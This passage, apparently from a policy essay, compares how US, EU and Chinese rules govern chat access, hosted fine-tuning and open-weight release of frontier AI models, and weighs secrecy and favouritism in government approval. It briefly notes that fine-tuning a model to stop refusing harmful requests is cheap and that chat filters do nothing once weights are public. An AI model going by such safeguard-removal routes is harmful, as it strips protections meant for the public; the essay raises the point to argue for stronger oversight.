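Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted in June. But the company's own draft bill, which leaked in October, falls short of that position. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

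### Rules for published weights

American law may protect publishing weights more strongly than selling hosted access. Some commenters on the NTIA's study argued that weights, like source code, are speech under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

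If courts treat model weights as speech, a rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing them would be very hard to defend. The legal case for government approval would then be weakest for open-weight release, the one step a developer can't reverse.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. The main duties for a model with systemic risk are the same whether it is open or closed. The developer must test it (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

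The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is effective only for hosted services, so developers of open models need to fulfil their duties to test and reduce risk before release.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model, including by fine-tuning, as the provider of a new one, usually when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, that would be about 700,000 hours. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule doesn't cover most people who make a model dangerous.

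China's binding rules focus on services. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this kind of control as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output.

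The measures exclude developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly cover a company that only posts weights for people abroad to download. A non-binding Chinese safety framework from September 2025 does warn that flaws in a widely reused model can spread to products built on it. But when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, it presented the delay as its own safety decision.

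### Which rules distinguish the levels of access

Of these policies, the NTIA's options come closest to matching the levels in a staged release.

| Policy | Chat | Hosted fine-tuning | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's 2024 options | Officials could decide who may run a model | Officials could decide who may fine-tune it | Bans, export controls or licences |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary review | No separate rule | No separate rule |
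| EU AI Act | General duties, with more for systemic risk | Large modifications can create a new provider | Exemption from some duties, which ends at systemic risk |
| China's 2023 measures | Assessment of some public services | No separate rule | No clear coverage unless the developer also offers a public service |

Hashim and colleagues describe the three US bills in terms of release and deployment, and mention no separate rules for chat, fine-tuning and weights. If a law required approval only once, a developer could get a model approved for chat because its filters worked well, then publish the weights, where those filters do nothing. The law could close this large gap by requiring a new decision before each wider level of access, and tests under malicious fine-tuning before open-weight release.

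### What public authority can add

A legal minimum could stop companies from weakening their safeguards in response to each other, which OpenAI's framework limits only for OpenAI.

Governments can also improve the estimates behind a release decision. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence than a developer about how many groups are planning an attack and what skills they lack, which correspond to N and p in the formula for expected harm. Keeping the NSA's test classified also prevents developers from training their models on it and attackers from using its results to choose a model.

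But secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about military uses of AI, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Conner accepts that the June ban may have been legitimate, but sees this conflict as one reason not to assume that it was. The limits on GPT-5.6 show that Anthropic wasn't the only target, but officials may still have treated the two companies unequally. OpenAI didn't name any of its 20 or so approved customers at the time, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials had chosen them fairly.

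Conner describes a hypothetical in which the administration counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but it would be hard to notice because the framework is unpublished. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

Delay has been a smaller problem so far. The ban lasted 19 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 12, both short compared with the lag of several months between closed and open models. The risk-analysis company RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow US developers and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. Two short delays aren't enough to test that prediction, and longer or less predictable ones could have a larger effect.

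Foreign open-weight models are harder for governments to control. Export controls worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic still held the model and could switch it off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. An American rule might stop a US cloud company from hosting a Chinese model, but it would not remove the copies on private machines.

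National rules are still worth having while the most capable models are American and closed, because keeping those weights private gives defenders months to prepare. A government could classify the test questions and the intelligence behind them, but still publish who decides, which levels of access need approval, how long a review may take and how a developer can appeal.
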